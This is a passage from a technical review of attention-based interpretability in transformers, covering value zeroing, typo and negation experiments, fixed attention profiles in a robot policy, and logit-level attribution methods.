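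Attention weights did better in models with no encoder, where the attention layer received plain word vectors. It took far fewer removals to change the decision in these models, and removing words in order of attention weight worked about as well as removing them in gradient order, or better. A recurrent network spreads information about each word across many positions, so the weight on a position no longer measures how much the model uses the word there. The same problem should arise in the upper layers of a transformer, although Serrano and Smith didn't test self-attention or multiple heads.

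One reply to such results is that they test attention as an explanation, not as a mechanism. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make this distinction when reviewing the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Inferring reasons from a trained model's weights explains its decisions after the fact, while finding the mechanism requires causal interventions. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter, who joined the dispute in 2019, with separating plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict the effects of such interventions. A map of attention weights can therefore make sense to people even if it doesn't predict those effects.

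### Measuring content with the pattern held fixed

Value zeroing, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, brought this kind of test to transformers in 2023. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* evaluated it on sentences where a single cue word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the cue "pictures" determines that the hidden word is "do" rather than "does". BERT preferred the correct form 96% of the time, so it must have used the cue words.

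Raw attention weights gave the cue words even less importance than random scores did. Value zeroing gave them more importance than the other measures of mixing did, across all layers. The table shows rank correlations from two further tests, for BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task.

| Measure of importance | Agreement with a probe | Agreement with blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
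| Attention weight times value length | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the hidden word's vector whether the cue is singular or plural. A good measure should give the cue more importance in layers where the probe succeeds. BERT has only 12 layers, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 is weak evidence. The last column compares each measure, combined across layers, with the effect of blanking out a word in the input. Value zeroing agrees best with this effect, but the agreement is still low. One reason may be that blanking out a word also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern, which value zeroing keeps fixed.

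How much information a token receives from other tokens in total is less certain. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* disputes the low estimate in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, because a token's own vector already contains information that earlier layers brought from other tokens. The vector can therefore be mixed even when the update in one layer is small.

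Value zeroing leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so it can't show whether the pattern itself holds information. To test that, researchers have to replace the pattern and the content separately.

### Clean attention on misspelled text

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tried such an exchange with maths word problems from GSM8K. To make typos, they swapped neighbouring letters in 10% of the words, as in "meltde" for "melted". A misspelled word often breaks into unusual tokens, which attract extra attention, so a typo changes both the pattern and the content. On 100 problems per model, the typos lowered accuracy by 14 to 34 percentage points.

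To restore the pattern, Zhu and colleagues recorded the attention logits from a run on the correct text, inserted them into the run on the misspelled text and recomputed the softmax. Where one clean token corresponded to $K$ fragments, they subtracted $\log K$ from each fragment's logit, so that the fragments together counted as one token in the softmax. Inserting the corrected logits reduced the share of attention on fragments from 12.1% to 8.9%, close to the 7.9% in the clean run. Without the correction, the share rose to 14.5%.

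They restored the content by replacing the fragments' starting vectors with those of the clean tokens. The table shows the percentage of the lost accuracy that each change recovered. A negative number means accuracy fell below its level with the typos alone.

| What was restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention logits | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
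| Starting vectors | +56 | +25 | −27 | +21 |
| Both | +71 | +54 | +45 | −50 |

Restoring clean logits alone made every model worse, and the harm is statistically clear in all of them except Mistral. Llama lost about 14 percentage points this way, on top of the 34 it lost to typos. Restoring the starting vectors alone produced a clear gain only in Llama, while restoring both produced a clear gain in every model except Qwen. The percentages for Qwen are the least reliable because it lost only 14 points to typos.

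In all four models, the two changes together recovered more than the sum of what each recovered alone. In Llama, the combination recovered 71%, compared with a sum of 15%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention is useful only when the content it selects is intact. They think the model normally reconstructs the intended words from the fragments, so a pattern from the clean text makes it attend to the right places but retrieve the wrong tokens.

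The experiment may not fully separate pattern from content. Zhu and colleagues describe how they restored the starting vectors but don't mention keeping the misspelled run's logits fixed. If the model recomputed its logits from the restored vectors, much of the pattern was restored too. Restoring both the logits and the vectors should nearly recreate the clean run, but it recovered at most 71% of the lost accuracy and made Qwen worse. Supplying the clean tokens fully restored accuracy in all four models. Swapping in the clean values must therefore do some damage itself, which could account for part of the harm from clean logits.

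Their test of suppressing attention is weaker. They reduced attention to tokens with unusual vectors in Llama, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by as much as 31 points. They take this as evidence that the model needs its attention to the fragments. But the edit multiplies each weight by

$$\sigma(-\lambda s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the distance of token $j$'s vector from the average vector and $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.9. A distance can't be negative, so this factor is never above 0.5. At a distance of 10 with $\lambda = 0.5$, it is about 0.007. The formula doesn't renormalise the weights, so it weakens attention to every token and says little about the fragments.

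Another of their experiments is more relevant to blocking. They put typos in maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence, either in the relevant text or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Typos in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while those in the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fragments in the irrelevant text also attracted attention, so if fragments did harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the problem, they should have done so in both places.

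This is evidence against blocking by fragments, but probably little attention was displaced. In the exchange experiment, the other tokens still received about 95% of their former attention after the rise from 7.9% to 12.1%. A source that takes 73% of a head's attention, as the question does in one T5 head, could have a much larger effect.

### When the content stays the same

Sometimes a model changes its answer by attending differently to nearly unchanged content. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models they tested repeated their original answer to 37% to 71% of the negated questions. The researchers examined the internals of Gemma 3-12B and three other models in cases where the answer changed appropriately.

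Yoon and colleagues replaced everything the final token received from "Spain" under one question with what it received from "Spain" under the other, which had a large effect on the answer. The replaced quantity is a sum of weights times values, so either the weights or the values could have caused the effect. Intervening on each separately showed that the effect came mainly from the weights. When the question contains "not", some heads at the final token attend less to "Spain" and retrieve less of the information that supports "Madrid".

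In Gemma, however, the negation reaches the final token as content, becomes part of that token's queries and then changes the attention pattern. Information about "not" first moves to words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and then to the final token, in layers 22 to 25. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of negation from the final token's vector at around layer 25, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, and the outputs of later attention layers moved back towards those for the original question.

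### A fixed pattern in the robot policy

An attention pattern can also be essential without containing any information about the current input. In the robot policy, Zheng and colleagues replaced the attention weights among the 50 planned actions with fixed averages in all 18 layers. For each head, they averaged the weight from one action to another at each relative position, such as one step later or five steps earlier, and used those averages for every action in every scene.

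The edit did not change each action's total attention to the other planned actions or its weights on the images and the instruction. For each of three tasks, the researchers used a profile from the other two. They also tried shuffling the profile's relative positions, assigning its weights to the wrong actions, and using uniform weights. The last column shows how much the actions within a plan differed from one another, relative to the unedited model.

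| Weights among planned actions | Successes out of 150 | Variation within a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58 | 1.000 |
| Fixed profile | 64 | 0.752 |
| Fixed profile, positions shuffled | 5 | 0.194 |
| Fixed profile, actions permuted | 6 | 0.096 |
| Uniform | 6 | 0.024 |

The gain from 58 to 64 could be due to chance, but the fixed profile worked far better than the other replacements. Because it is the same in every scene, it can't encode where the cabinet handle is. The robot must get that information through the values or through attention to the images and the instruction, which the edit left free to vary.

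The profile does supply order. With uniform weights, each head gives every planned action the same average of the actions' values, up to scale, and the planned actions become almost identical. The model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys, so position affects these heads through the logits. This resembles the earlier proof that a pattern of weights can reveal a token's position, but here the effect appears in a trained model.

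On two further tasks, which Zheng and colleagues hadn't used to estimate any of the profiles, the fixed profile reduced successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21 out of 50. These tasks may need a different fixed profile, or attention among the actions may need to change with the scene.

### Why some methods analyse logits

Knowing what information a head moves from a token doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues had this problem with attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features (recognisable concepts such as "name of an aunt or uncle") influence one another. Their earlier graphs treated the attention pattern as a constant, so in the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph showed that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier mention of the name, but not why the heads attended to that mention.

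Their solution is to break logits into pairs of features. If the vector at the receiving token is a sum of features $f_a$, and the vector at the source a sum of features $g_b$, then the logit is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a \sum_b f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b$$

In practice, the sum also includes terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. Each term for a pair of features is the amount that pair raises or lowers the logit. An attention weight can't be broken down this simply, because the softmax makes it depend on the logits of all the other sources too.

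Kamath and colleagues used this method on the banana example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the last word is "red". They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. A pair of features such as "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention logits in one group and lowers them in the other.

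Since "banana" comes before the colour, the causal mask ensures that its vector is the same in both prompts. For one head $c$ from the matching group and one head $d$ from the mismatching group, in the same layer, the combined contribution from "banana" is

$$a_c\, W_O^{c} W_V^{c}\, x_{\text{banana}} + a_d\, W_O^{d} W_V^{d}\, x_{\text{banana}}$$

Only the weights $a_c$ and $a_d$ can differ between the prompts. The matching heads turn the vector into a feature for plausible properties, and the mismatching heads turn it into one for discordant statements. Later layers therefore receive evidence for "Yes" or "No" depending on which weight is larger. When the researchers strengthened "red" and weakened "yellow" in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from one group to the other, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

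This is the clearest case of a trained model passing information through the attention pattern itself. Later layers can distinguish the two cases only because the two groups of heads turn the same vector into different outputs.

Breaking down a logit doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the weight can be high when the logits for other tokens are low. The method of Kamath and colleagues doesn't yet find these cases automatically. Other heads can also compensate for an edit. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the researchers had to edit about 3% to 10% of its heads, but they needed to edit fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

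Ignoring the logits has worked better for a different purpose, estimating how much each word affects a BERT classifier's output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the layers as credit. One treats attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values. The other gives half of it to the weights and passes that half through the softmax to the queries and keys.

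The researchers compared both versions with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records how the output changes. On SST, a set of short texts, the version with constant weights had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, against 0.22 for the version that went through the softmax. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, which has longer texts, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When the researchers instead deleted words in order of credit on SST, the softmax version separated important from unimportant words slightly better, scoring 0.83 against 0.79.

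Changes in the logits may still matter despite these results, because leave-one-out removes a word with the attention mask, which also renormalises the remaining weights. The softmax version probably does worse because it assigns credit badly. You et al. point out that it relies on the slope of the softmax at the current logits, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a word altogether.

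The rule has another flaw. If $R_{a_j}$ is the credit that arrives at the weight on source $j$, the credit passed to its logit is

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

Suppose two sources have equal logits, and their weights receive credit of 2 and 0. If both logits are 0, the rule assigns them no credit. If both are 10, it assigns them 10 and −10. Both weights are 0.5 in either case and the model's output is the same, so the credit depends on a constant that the softmax discards. A better rule for the logits might therefore improve on treating the weights as constants. There is room for improvement, since a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the leave-one-out scores.
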